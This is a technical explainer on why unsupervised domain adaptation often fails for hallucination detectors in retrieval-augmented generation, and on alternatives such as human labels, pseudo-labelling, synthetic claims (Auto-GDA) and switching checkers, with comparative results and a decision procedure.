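When an adapted detector does no better than its source-only control, the cause may lie in the training method, the target text or the labels. The bound that earlier helped to interpret the distance between domains also helps to separate these possibilities. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier *f* in a given class,

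target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + joint error,

plus a correction for estimating the divergence from a finite sample.

The source error is the share of source pairs that *f* gets wrong. Any two classifiers in the class disagree with each other at some rate on source text and at some rate on target text. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any two classifiers. The joint error (the earlier *C*) is the sum of the source and target errors of *f*\*, the single classifier that does best on both domains together.

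The proof takes three steps:

1. The target error of *f* is at most the target error of *f*\* plus the rate at which *f* and *f*\* disagree on target text.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source text plus half the divergence.
3. Their rate of disagreement on source text is at most the sum of their two source errors.

The bound is useful as a list of what can go wrong, but it could not be used to predict a detector's accuracy even if the measured divergence were small. The largest Auto-GDA target set has 3,661 unlabelled pairs. With that many pairs per domain and a linear classifier on 768 features, the finite-sample correction alone is about 7.7 at 95% confidence, well above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing the correction to 0.1 would take about 45 million pairs per domain.

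CORAL and DANN lower the source error and some measure of divergence. The joint error also depends on the encoder, and nothing in either method's loss keeps it low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which perfect alignment raises the joint error from 0 to 1. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5, while target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. Before alignment, the joint error is 0 because a classifier that labels everything from −0.5 to 1.5 positive makes no mistakes in either domain.

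Now suppose an encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the range from 0 to 1, so the divergence is zero. But the source positives now lie above 0.5 and the target positives below it. Any label a classifier gives a point is wrong in exactly one domain, so its source and target error rates always sum to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target input wrong.

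A few hundred labelled target pairs are enough to check whether alignment has removed or scrambled information that the task needs. The test is to freeze the encoders of the control and the adapted detector, fit a linear classifier on each with labelled pairs from both domains, and add up each classifier's held-out error rates in the two domains. A higher sum for the adapted detector, such as 0.31 against 0.22 for the control, means that information has been lost or scrambled. Leemann and colleagues ran a similar test, fine-tuning adapted and original detectors on the same target labels, and found them about equally good. But they did not freeze the encoders, so fine-tuning may have repaired some damage.

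The possible causes below come roughly in order of the effort needed to test them.

### Different shares of grounded claims

The DANN example with Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 showed that perfectly matched features cause false alarms when hallucination rates differ. With matched features, a detector accepts the same share of claims in both domains, so its source and target error rates sum to at least the difference between the domains' shares of grounded claims. If 50% of source claims and 90% of target claims are grounded, the sum is at least 40%. A detector that accepts 50% of claims can be perfect on the source but wrongly rejects at least 40% of the target claims, and one that accepts 70% gets at least 20% wrong in each domain.

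MNLI and RAGTruth differ by almost as much. For every MNLI premise, a crowd worker wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory sentence (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) confirms that the 393,000 pairs are balanced across the three labels, so a third are grounded. The table compares this share with those calculated from the counts in *RAGTruth*.

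| Target, with MNLI as the source | Grounded responses | Smallest possible sum of the two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 70.9% | 0.38 |
| Summaries | 70.2% | 0.37 |
| Data-to-text | 31.4% | 0.02 |
| Summaries by GPT-3.5 only | 94.3% | 0.61 |
| Summaries by Mistral 7B only | 34.6% | 0.01 |

Two of these targets contain summaries of the same articles by different generators, but perfect alignment would do almost no harm on one and severe harm on the other. The F1 scores suggest that about 82% of answers in the Auto-GDA test set for question answering are grounded, which would make the smallest possible sum about 0.49.

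This argument concerns errors at a fixed threshold, and ROC-AUC can fall less. In the example with 50% and 90%, suppose a perfect source detector gives only two scores, high and low. At best, all the ungrounded target claims and four ninths of the grounded ones get the low score, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.78. With more than two possible scores, the ranking could still be perfect, though the training objective doesn't make that likely.

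The argument also applies much less to Deep CORAL, which matches covariances and ignores differences in means. If grounded claims sit at +1 on some feature and ungrounded claims at −1, the feature's variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of grounded claims. This is 0.89 for MNLI and 0.83 for RAGTruth question answering, so CORAL's penalty has little difference to remove, and its drop in performance on RAGTruth probably has another cause. The argument still applies to DANN, which also penalizes differences in means.

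Zhao and colleagues proved a related lower bound that also covers partial alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (*D*_label − *D*_feature)²,

provided *D*_label is at least as large as *D*_feature. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. One compares the label shares of the two domains and the other compares their features. For shares of 50% and 90%, *D*_label is 0.383, so with perfectly matched features the errors sum to at least ½ × 0.383² = 0.07. That is much weaker than the 0.40 from simple counting. Its advantage is that it uses a distance closely related to what DANN minimises, so it ties the minimum error directly to the progress of alignment. The bound also holds when each domain has its own encoder. Neither argument gives a guarantee when the shares are equal, as the example with errors summing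 to 1 shows, since half the inputs there are positive in both domains.

Zhao and colleagues tested DANN on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) notes that the fall was clearer when the class proportions differed more. But a falling curve alone does not prove that this difference caused the fall. DANN also failed on Amazon reviews, where positive and negative reviews are equally common in every domain.

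To test for label shift, a team can label 100 randomly chosen target pairs. If 70 are grounded, the 95% interval for the true share of grounded pairs is roughly 61% to 79%. The team then resamples the source batches to match the target share and trains both the adapted detector and its control on them. If the adapted detector then performs as well as the control, label shift probably caused its earlier shortfall.

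Pooling responses from several tasks can hide why adaptation did not help. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that artifacts of a RAGTruth task may correlate with the label, and recommends separate scores for each task. A detector that simply flagged every response to a data-to-text prompt would still get a ROC-AUC of 0.68 on the pooled responses, because 56% of hallucinated responses but only 19% of clean ones come from that task. Alignment that removed this shortcut would lower the pooled score without making the detector worse at comparing claims with evidence.

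### Small edits that reverse the label

One of the *RAGTruth* examples concerns advice on ultrasound scans. The evidence recommends 3D scans between 20 and 32 weeks, and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. Consider two claims based on it:

- "The best pictures come from week 24 onwards."
- "The best pictures come from week 20 onwards."

The first is close to what the evidence supports, at least about when the period starts, and the second is wrong. Both numbers appear in the evidence, so matching words does not help distinguish them.

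When two claims differ only in a number, none of the four methods teaches the detector from unlabelled text which claim is right. Continued pretraining (DAPT) trains the model to predict whichever number the claim contains, and with 10% masking and a single pass, it masks the number in only a tenth of such claims. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) would make the detector treat the two claims alike only if its perturbations could turn one number's embedding into the other's, and SMART's default limit on their size is far too small for that.

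CORAL and DANN do not capture the distinction. If the encoder swapped the feature vectors of the two target claims, the covariance matrix and the discriminator's loss would not change. Only training on the source labels can lead the encoder to match the vectors to the correct claims, and only if what it learns from those labels also applies to the target domain.

Leemann and colleagues conjecture that such edits may be why training on synthetic claims beat the classical methods. Their results for different source datasets allow a rough test. If adaptation failed because it blurred small differences, source data rich in label-reversing edits should limit the damage, because blurring those differences would raise the source loss. PAWS and VitaminC contain many near-identical texts with different labels, yet DANN did worst with the source data listed as FEVER, PAWS and VitaminC. With SummEdits,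 which consists largely of lightly edited summaries, DANN's performance fell much less, but masked language modelling had its largest drop. These results show no consistent protective effect, though the test is weaker because the first source may really have been MNLI.

Other evidence counts against edits as the main explanation. Plain fine-tuning on SummEdits hardly changed ROC-AUC on RAGTruth, unlike fine-tuning on synthetic claims about RAGTruth's own documents, so training on edits alone was not enough. Most hallucinations in RAGTruth are also not altered details, since annotators found far more baseless additions than conflicts with the evidence, especially in question answering. The conjecture plausibly explains why unlabelled text adds little, but not the size or pattern of the losses.

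A team can test its own detector without annotation. The team takes a sentence from the evidence that contains a number and uses it as a claim, which is grounded by construction. It then replaces the number with another from the same evidence, discards the few cases where the new claim happens to be true, and measures how often the detector scores the original above the altered copy. If this rate falls from 92% for the control to 78% for the adapted detector, adaptation has made the detector less sensitive to details. Copied sentences are easier than real claims, so a good result is less informative than a bad one.

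### Different rules for what counts as hallucinated

The earlier example about Paris showed how the covariate shift assumption can fail when annotators in two domains follow different guidelines. Published datasets do differ in their annotation guidelines.

Labels differ most clearly for true details that are missing from the evidence, which can be hallucinations in one dataset and acceptable in another. *RAGTruth* counts a detail missing from the evidence, such as the name of a local officer, as a hallucination even if it may be true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts this faithfulness criterion with factual correctness, under which only contradictions and untrue claims count.

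Missing values cause a similar problem. Suppose a restaurant's record leaves the field for outdoor seating empty, and the generated description says the restaurant has no outdoor seating. *RAGTruth* treats this as baseless information because the records normally express a negative as "False" or "No". Annotators of other datasets could reasonably read an empty field as "no".

Datasets also differ on which statements they exempt from being called hallucinations. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) labels some sentences "Supplementary" and counts them as faithful. *HalluScore* (2026), which tests answers without retrieved documents, classifies a wrong answer as an error, not a hallucination, if the model expresses uncertainty. MNLI's instructions are looser still. Annotators had to write a sentence that was "necessarily true or appropriate" given the premise, and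 "appropriate" allows ordinary assumptions that a strict annotator would reject.

Unlabelled text does not show whether the labelling rules have changed between source and target, so no unsupervised method can remove the errors that such a change causes. If 10% of target answers add a true statement that the source rules accept and the target rules reject, a detector that follows the source rules perfectly is wrong on those 10%.

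Annotation mistakes limit the measured score even when both domains follow the same rules. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses, but they could still have missed the same errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a refined set of annotations that differs from the original in 1,546 cases, including 676 in which the original marked no hallucination. About a quarter of the 3,540 added spans are numerical or logical errors. For example, the original annotators missed a small inconsistency about an illness that affected 95 passengers and 5 crew.

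*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) likewise found that human adjudicators changed their decisions when they saw a language model's reasons for its verdict. These reasons may help people correct real oversights, but they could also persuade people to accept a wrong verdict, so the revised labels are not necessarily correct.

To check whether the source and target labeling rules differ, someone who knows the source guidelines can relabel 50 to 100 target pairs without seeing their existing labels. Disagreements that cluster in one category, such as true additions, point to different rules, while scattered ones look more like mistakes. RAGTruth allows a quicker check because its annotators flagged spans that may be true and spans that result from empty fields. A team can treat responses as grounded if all their marked spans carry either flag, then recompute the score. If the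 score rises sharply, the detector's predictions followed a different rule from the labels, and the remedy is to decide which rule to use and label accordingly.

### Too little target text

Leemann and colleagues note that scarce target data makes it hard to estimate the target distribution, which can hinder traditional adaptation. Their smallest target dataset has 171 training texts. Adding 171 source texts gives 342 points in a space of 768 features, and a linear discriminator can separate almost any 342 such points perfectly, even if their domain labels are random. DANN's discriminator could therefore separate samples from two identical domains, and the encoder would learn to remove chance differences between them. Having too few points for the number of features also makes it hard for CORAL to estimate a covariance matrix from small batches.

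In the experiments of Malik and colleagues, DANN was far more stable on the large MNLI genres than on the small sets of Amazon reviews, which fits this explanation. But the two tasks also differ in other ways. More text is clearly not enough, since CORAL and DANN had far more unlabelled reviews in WILDS 2.0 and still did not beat source-only training. Dataset size also does not explain the pattern in the Auto-GDA comparison, where the largest average gain came on the dataset with 171 texts, though its test set is too small for this to be strong evidence.

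A learning curve can show whether more target text would help. The adapted detector is trained on a quarter, a half and all of the target text, with several seeds and the same number of training steps each time. If target performance is still rising when the detector uses all the text, collecting more is worthwhile, and a running RAG system supplies it easily. The test set must be large enough to detect the changes, and the adversarial weight may need retuning for each amount of text.

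### An encoder that already knows the domain

A modern encoder may have been pretrained on so much text like the target's that adaptation adds nothing. The masking loss and the gap to the target-supervised reference help test this. If the masking loss is no higher on target text than on source text of similar length, DAPT can add little.

In the Auto-GDA comparison, this explanation fits SummEdits well, because even target labels barely improved the detector there. It doesn't fit RAGTruth question answering, where labels helped greatly. A detector can also model a domain's language well and still classify claims badly. In that case, the masking loss on target text is low but the gap to the reference is large, and labels are more likely to help than more text.

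### When alignment can work

Some of these problems have partial remedies. If label shares are the trouble, a method can align the features within each class instead of over the whole domain. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) develops this idea, and calls methods that learn invariant features while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ. The condition to aim for is

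pₛ(*h* | *y*) = pₜ(*h* | *y*) for both grounded and ungrounded claims.

Alignment provably works when it matches the feature distribution of grounded claims across the two domains, and also that of ungrounded claims. The detector then accepts the same fraction of each class in both domains at any threshold, so its ROC-AUC is identical. If it accepts 90% of grounded claims and 10% of ungrounded ones, its error is 10% regardless of the share of each class.

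The condition involves target labels, which are unavailable in unsupervised adaptation. The detector's own predictions are a common substitute, but using them fails when they are inaccurate. In RAGTruth question answering, for example, 70.9% of claims are grounded. If the detector is right for 70% of the claims in each class, about 51% of those it classifies as ungrounded are actually grounded. Class-wise alignment would then pull more grounded claims than ungrounded ones towards the source's ungrounded cluster.

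Reweighting takes less information, because it needs only the target's label shares. The method multiplies the loss of each source pair, in both the classification and the alignment terms, by

*w*(*y*) = pₜ(*y*) / pₛ(*y*).

For adaptation from MNLI to RAGTruth question answering, each grounded source pair gets a weight of 0.709/0.333 = 2.13, and each ungrounded pair gets 0.291/0.667 = 0.44. The weighted source then has the same share of grounded pairs as the target, so matching the features no longer forces errors.

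Lipton and colleagues showed in 2018 how to estimate the target share without labels. If a detector accepts 90% of grounded and 10% of ungrounded source claims, and 66.7% of target claims, the estimated grounded share *q* solves

0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.667,

which gives *q* = 0.709. This relies on the detector having the same acceptance rates in the target, which is the very thing that a domain shift puts in doubt. If the true rates there are 70% and 30%, it accepts 58.4% of target claims and the estimate drops to 0.60. If it accepts 95% of target claims regardless of their labels, much as the unadapted DeBERTa seems to have done on RAGTruth question answering, the equation gives an impossible share of 1.06. Labelling 100 pairs is more reliable. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* lists the question of when label shares can be aligned without target labels as an open problem.

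Aligning whole domains can also succeed under stricter conditions. Zhao and colleagues give an upper bound on the target error that replaces the joint error with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. Under this bound, the target error must be low if the source error is low, the feature distributions match, and the same rule labels the features in both domains. Together, these conditions imply equal label shares, so a difference in shares shows that at least one condition fails, but equal shares do not show that the labelling rules agree.

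A team considering VADA can test the cluster assumption of Shu and colleagues on its own data by clustering the target feature vectors and labelling ten pairs from each of the largest clusters. If most of these clusters contain both grounded and ungrounded claims, moving the decision boundary out of them will not separate the two kinds of claim.

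## Choosing what to do when unlabelled text is not enough

None of the four classical methods provides labels showing which target claims are grounded. People can label a few pairs, a stronger checker can label many, or a language model can write new claims whose labels are known in advance. A team can also use a different checker instead of adapting its detector.

Leemann and colleagues tried all three sources of labels on the DeBERTa detector from their main comparison. The table gives mean ROC-AUC over their four datasets, then the mean without LFQA-Verification, which has 65 test pairs. AlignScore is a general grounding checker that splits long inputs into smaller pieces.

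| Training data | What it requires | Mean | Mean without LFQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unadapted) | Nothing | 0.708 | 0.729 |
| Small labelled sets | 35 to 143 human labels | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| Target pairs labelled by AlignScore | Target answers, a local checker | 0.829 | 0.816 |
| Target pairs labelled by Vectara's HHEM-2.1 | Target answers, a local checker | 0.844 | 0.833 |
| Target pairs labelled by GPT-4o | Target answers, a paid judge | 0.862 | 0.857 |
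| Synthetic claims | Target documents, a few example answers, a language model | 0.858 | 0.832 |
| Auto-GDA | The same, plus a checker, rewriting tools and labels for tuning | 0.878 | 0.862 |
| All target labels | 171 to 3,661 human labels | 0.885 | 0.877 |

Every option in the table did better on average than the best classical method, which reached 0.775.

### A few human labels

Training on the small labelled sets that Leemann and colleagues had set aside for tuning helped more on some datasets than on others. With 143 labels, ROC-AUC on RAGTruth question answering rose from 0.530 to 0.750, still far below the 0.890 that the full training set gave. On RAGTruth summaries, 125 labels raised it only from 0.782 to 0.784. On SummEdits, 60 labels gave 0.890, close to the 0.898 from full supervision.

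Labelling 143 pairs takes about 12 hours, assuming five minutes per pair, and careless labelling would waste much of that time. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG*, a second round of annotation on 408 RAGTruth examples raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865. Two people should therefore label each pair independently and discuss their disagreements.

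Labels in the right format can be more useful than a much larger number of labels in another format. Rathmayr and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal states of language models reading a finished response. On RAGTruth, classifiers trained on 15,090 of its human-labelled responses scored 0.16 to 0.24 higher in ROC-AUC than those trained on up to 428,619 question–answer pairs. The pairs had no evidence, and their labels came from word overlap with a reference answer. The gap in ROC-AUC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.21 when the researchers removed the largest other difference between the two setups.

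### Labels from a stronger checker

In pseudo-labelling, a large model (the teacher) labels the target pairs once, in advance, and the team fine-tunes its small detector (the student) on those labels. The teacher is too slow or expensive to check every live response, but it only has to label the training set. Labelling the largest Auto-GDA training set would cost about $15 at current prices, based on gpt-6-sol's cost per response on RAGTruth.

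The table gives each teacher's own ROC-AUC, followed by that of the DeBERTa student it trained.

| Teacher | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth QA | LFQA-Verification | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.729 → 0.737 | 0.822 → 0.836 | 0.904 → 0.870 | 0.894 → 0.874 |
| HHEM-2.1 | 0.805 → 0.814 | 0.854 → 0.879 | 0.648 → 0.879 | 0.590 → 0.805 |
| GPT-4o | 0.892 → 0.828 | 0.865 → 0.866 | 0.896 → 0.876 | 0.880 → 0.878 |
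| Student before training | 0.782 | 0.530 | 0.645 | 0.876 |

A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are scattered, because they follow no simple rule that the student could learn. But a poor teacher can make the student worse. HHEM-2.1, which was weak on SummEdits, lowered the student's score there by 0.071, and AlignScore lowered it by 0.045 on RAGTruth summaries. A team should test a teacher on labelled target pairs before using it.

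Systematic mistakes are the greater danger because the student can learn to repeat them. Cheng and colleagues found that language models often accept claims when part of the evidence is missing, and a student trained on such verdicts would probably learn to do the same. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, label noise that depended on the example, as a teacher's mistakes do, significantly reduced the accuracy of trained detectors.

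### Claims written to order

A team with plenty of target documents but few target answers can have a language model write the claims. Leemann and colleagues gave a model a document and up to four real claims about it, to convey their style and length. They told the model that some of these claims contained errors, because nobody had labelled them. They used one version of the prompt to request new claims that the document fully supports, and another to request claims with at least one plausible detail that the document contradicts or does not contain. They labelled each new claim according to the prompt that produced it.

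Fine-tuning on these claims alone raised the mean to 0.858, closing 84% of the gap between the unadapted detector and full supervision. This step produced the largest gain in the procedure and needs only prompts and an ordinary training run.

The labels can be wrong, however, because the model may put an error in a "grounded" claim or fail to add one to an "ungrounded" claim. Hallucinations written on request can also be too easy to detect. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that a fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where the hallucinations were requested, but only 66 to 69% on benchmarks with natural ones.

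Auto-GDA, short for Automatic Generative Domain Adaptation, tries to improve the synthetic claims in six steps:

1. A language model writes claims for each target document, with grounded and ungrounded equally likely. The number per document ranged from 4 to 32, depending on the dataset.
2. A teacher gives each claim a certainty *r*, its estimate of the probability that the claim is grounded.
3. Rewriting tools make twelve variants of each claim. Six come from masking a fifth of the words and asking Claude 3 Haiku to fill the gaps, three from a paraphrasing model, and three from deleting a random sentence. Each variant keeps the original's label.
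4. A formula updates the certainty of each variant.
5. A selection score picks the best claims from the originals and variants together, keeping as many as step 1 produced.
6. Steps 3 to 5 can run again before the detector trains on the result. Leemann and colleagues used two rounds for RAGTruth and one for the other datasets.

The update in step 4 is

*r*_new = *r* · *T* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *T*),

where *T* is the teacher's probability that the original claim entails the variant. If *r* is 0.9 and *T* is 0.95, the new certainty is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A second rewrite with the same *T* would lower it to 0.82. The teacher compares two short, similar claims here, which should be easier than comparing the variant with a whole document.

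The formula assumes that a change of meaning reverses the label, which is unreasonable for hallucinations because most random changes to a hallucination produce another hallucination. If an ungrounded claim has an *r* of 0.1 and the variant says something quite different (*T* = 0.05), the new certainty is again 0.86. This error does little damage, because the variant still has the label "ungrounded" and the selection score penalises the mismatch.

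Sentence deletion can cause an error that the score does not detect. Suppose one sentence in a four-sentence claim is hallucinated, and the tool deletes it. The other three sentences are grounded, but they follow from the original claim, so *T* is near 1 and *r* stays near 0.1. The shortened claim then enters the training data with the wrong label.

The selection score in step 5 is

distance² + λ_d · (label penalty) − λ_u · (utility),

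and the claims with the lowest scores win. The distance runs from the claim's embedding to that of the nearest real claim about the same document. For a claim labelled grounded with *r* of at least 0.5, the label penalty works out to (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 0.11 at *r* = 0.9 and 1 at *r* = 0.5. Utility is the current detector's cross-entropy loss on the claim, so it favours claims that the detector gets wrong.

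Selecting by utility can favour mislabelled claims, because the detector also appears to be wrong when the label is wrong. On one of the RAGTruth tasks, selecting by utility alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.587, against 0.861 with all three terms. The recommended default sets both weights to the same value, between 20 and 50, which may not protect enough against bad labels. With both at 20, consider two claims labelled grounded and equally distant from real ones. The first has an *r* of 0.86 and a detector score of 0.6, so its last two terms come to 3.3 − 10.2 = −6.9. The second has an *r* of 0.6 and a detector score of 0.3, which gives 13.3 − 24.1 = −10.8. The second claim is chosen because its total is lower, even though its label is more doubtful.

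### What the extra steps buy

Auto-GDA reached a mean of 0.878, compared with 0.885 with all the target labels. Most of its advantage over the plain synthetic claims came from RAGTruth, where it gained about 0.04 on each task. The selection step is essential, because the mean fell to 0.835, below that of the plain claims, when Leemann and colleagues picked randomly from the originals and variants.

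Auto-GDA's advantage over pseudo-labels from GPT-4o is less convincing. Excluding LFQA-Verification, Auto-GDA averaged 0.862 and pseudo-labelling 0.857. A team with a few thousand real target answers can therefore expect about the same benefit from pseudo-labelling, which is much simpler. Synthetic claims make more sense when a team has many documents but few answers, for instance before a product launches.

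Auto-GDA's results depend on its teacher, and GPT-4o was not the best one. The mean score was 0.878 with the best small checker for each dataset as teacher. It was 0.865 with GPT-4o, possibly because GPT-4o's probabilities were unreliable, and 0.863 with the unadapted DeBERTa as its own teacher. On RAGTruth question answering, where DeBERTa started near chance, it scored 0.807 as its own teacher, lower than the 0.826 it reached with plain synthetic claims and no teacher.

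Leemann and colleagues' method also depends on labelled pairs, which they used to choose the teachers and both weights, running 50 trials per dataset. The best λ_d ranged from 0.02 on SummEdits to 199 on RAGTruth summaries, so a team can't simply copy the weights from another domain.

On one V100 graphics card, one round took just under seven minutes for the smallest dataset and 63 minutes for the largest. Fifty tuning trials on the largest would take more than two days if each repeated every step, but a team can save time by reusing the generated claims.

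Generating ever more claims does not help. The average score over the four datasets with plain synthetic claims fell from 0.859 at the usual amount to 0.832 at eight times as much. Leemann and colleagues suggest that the language model began to repeat itself. Each domain also needs its own model, and the documents must resemble what the RAG system will retrieve. About half of the synthetic claims are grounded, so the team has to reset the threshold if the real share is different.

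Later projects have changed how the claims are made. *SynClaimEval* (2025) corrupts a supported claim in two ways, producing one claim that the document contradicts and one that cannot be verified from it. The claims differ mainly in what decides the label, so a detector gains less from learning superficial signs. In *HAD* (2025), GPT-4o inserted errors into correct outputs and then checked the results, which removed almost 18% of the candidates. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a competition entry whose developers, much like a team with a new domain, had only a small labelled validation set, so they generated about 48,000 training examples.

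Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for strict filtering in *FaithLens*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter checker on existing labelled claims, with explanations written by another language model. They dropped examples if that model's answer did not match the label, if the explanation did not help, or if the example added little variety. This cut the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000 and raised the mean macro-F1 over 12 tasks from 81.2 to 86.4. A team with synthetic claims can copy the simplest filter by discarding every claim whose label differs from a strong judge's.

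### Using another checker

Switching to a different checker may make adaptation unnecessary. In the Auto-GDA study, AlignScore averaged 0.837 without any training on the target domain, higher than any classically adapted DeBERTa, and took about 114 milliseconds per check. GPT-4o averaged 0.883, but it is now an old model. Si and colleagues compared newer models on 12 tasks, including RAGTruth, and reported macro-F1 scores. They also gave the cost of 1,200 checks for the large models and for their own checker, FaithLens.

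| Checker | Parameters | Mean of 12 tasks | RAGTruth | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 75.6 | 83.6 | not given |
| FactCG | 435 million | 78.2 | 79.6 | not given |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 80.7 | 86.9 | not given |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 86.4 | 86.8 | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | undisclosed in the study | 84.4 | 85.9 | $1.20 |
| o3 | undisclosed in the study | 82.1 | 80.6 | $8.80 |
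| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed in the study | 86.1 | 89.2 | $15.30 |

FaithLens matches GPT-5.2 on average at less than a hundredth of the cost. But on RAGTruth, MiniCheck does as well as FaithLens, and even the small AlignScore beats o3. A good average score therefore does not guarantee good performance in a particular domain.

The language models' scores also depend on how a study tests them. On the 11 tasks that both studies include, o3-mini averages 79.2 in *FaithLens* and 87.0 in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025). The FaithLens checker averages 86.8 on those tasks. When a small checker outscores a large one, the gap may therefore reflect the large model's prompt more than its ability.

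The wording of the question matters for decision models too. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a general decision model, on responses to RAGTruth prompts. Its ROC-AUC was 0.788 with a generic question and 0.880 with a question about faithfulness. The faithfulness question came from the language-model judge that apparently also supplied the labels, so part of the gain may come from matching the judge's mistakes.

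Long answers are also hard to check because they mix several statements. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on peer-review comments about scientific papers. These comments often imply a claim without stating it. On reviews of language-processing papers, GPT-5.5 had a ROC-AUC of 0.632 and Jev only 0.499. They then had GPT-5.5 rewrite each comment as explicit statements, without reading the paper, and had Jev check each statement against the paper. They used the lowest statement score as the comment's score. This method reached 0.631 at a quarter of GPT-5.5's cost and in less than half its time. However, splitting claims changed the mean scores of Si and colleagues' checkers by at most half a point. Splitting probably helps only when claims are implicit or bundled together.

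Sending only suspicious cases to an expensive judge worked less well. Song and colleagues sent GPT-5.5 the 70% of comments that Jev ranked as most suspicious, and this scored 0.591 at 74% of the full cost. Jev ranked whole comments no better than chance, so it often filtered out the wrong ones. This design is worth using only if the first checker ranks target claims well.

The options differ more in speed than in price. Small encoders and hosted decision models return a verdict in a fraction of a second, but language models can take much longer. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation checking, measured median times from 1.06 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 19.09 seconds for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. For long claims about long documents, *InFi-Check* (2026) reports 34 and 38 seconds for two small reasoning checkers and around 50 for frontier models. FaithLens is cheap but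 not fast, because it also writes out its reasoning before the verdict. A timing test should include everything the checker needs, because Li and colleagues found that collecting a detector's inputs, such as extra sampled answers, often takes longer than scoring them.

Trained checkers can still do worse in a new domain. The classifiers that Rathmayr and colleagues built on language models' internal states scored 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, whose labels they were trained on. Without retraining, they scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering in HaluEval, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

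### A decision procedure

The evidence supports trying the simple options first:

1. Label about 200 random target pairs and keep them for testing. If the classes are roughly equal and ROC-AUC is near 0.80, the uncertainty is about ±0.06. That is enough to reject a bad checker but not to rank two good ones.
2. Test existing checkers that meet the latency limit. Below about 100 milliseconds, this usually means a small encoder. Half a second allows a hosted decision model, and several seconds allow a language-model judge. If one is accurate enough, use it and train nothing.
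3. If only a slow checker is accurate enough, use it as the teacher and pseudo-label the target pairs. The clearest results come from datasets with 2,500 to 3,700 pairs.
4. If there are documents but few answers, generate synthetic claims, discard those whose labels a strong judge disputes, and fine-tune on the rest. Add Auto-GDA's rewriting and selection only if there are separate labelled pairs for tuning.
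5. If the documents may not leave the organisation, run an open-weight teacher locally. If none is accurate enough, label a few hundred more pairs by hand for training.
6. Try a classical method only after these, and compare it with a source-only control. Continued pretraining is the most plausible candidate when there is a lot of target text in language that the encoder rarely saw.

The choice between checkers that make different kinds of error then depends on how harmful a missed hallucination is compared with a false alarm. Among 1,000 responses of which 100 are hallucinated, Perplexity Decider would miss about 32 and raise 29 false alarms at its RAGTruth error rates, while gpt-6-sol would miss about 6 and raise 259. Ignoring the price of the checks, gpt-6-sol is the better choice only if a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If 350 of the 1,000 responses are hallucinated,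 that threshold falls to about twice as harmful.

A team can also move the threshold of a single checker. If the checker's probabilities are well calibrated on the target domain and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the team should flag every response with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being hallucinated. *RAGScope* (2026) describes two ways to act on such a score. A system can send only the riskiest responses to a reviewer, which suits settings where mistakes do little harm and reviewers are scarce, or it can release only the safest responses automatically, which suits medical or legal answers.
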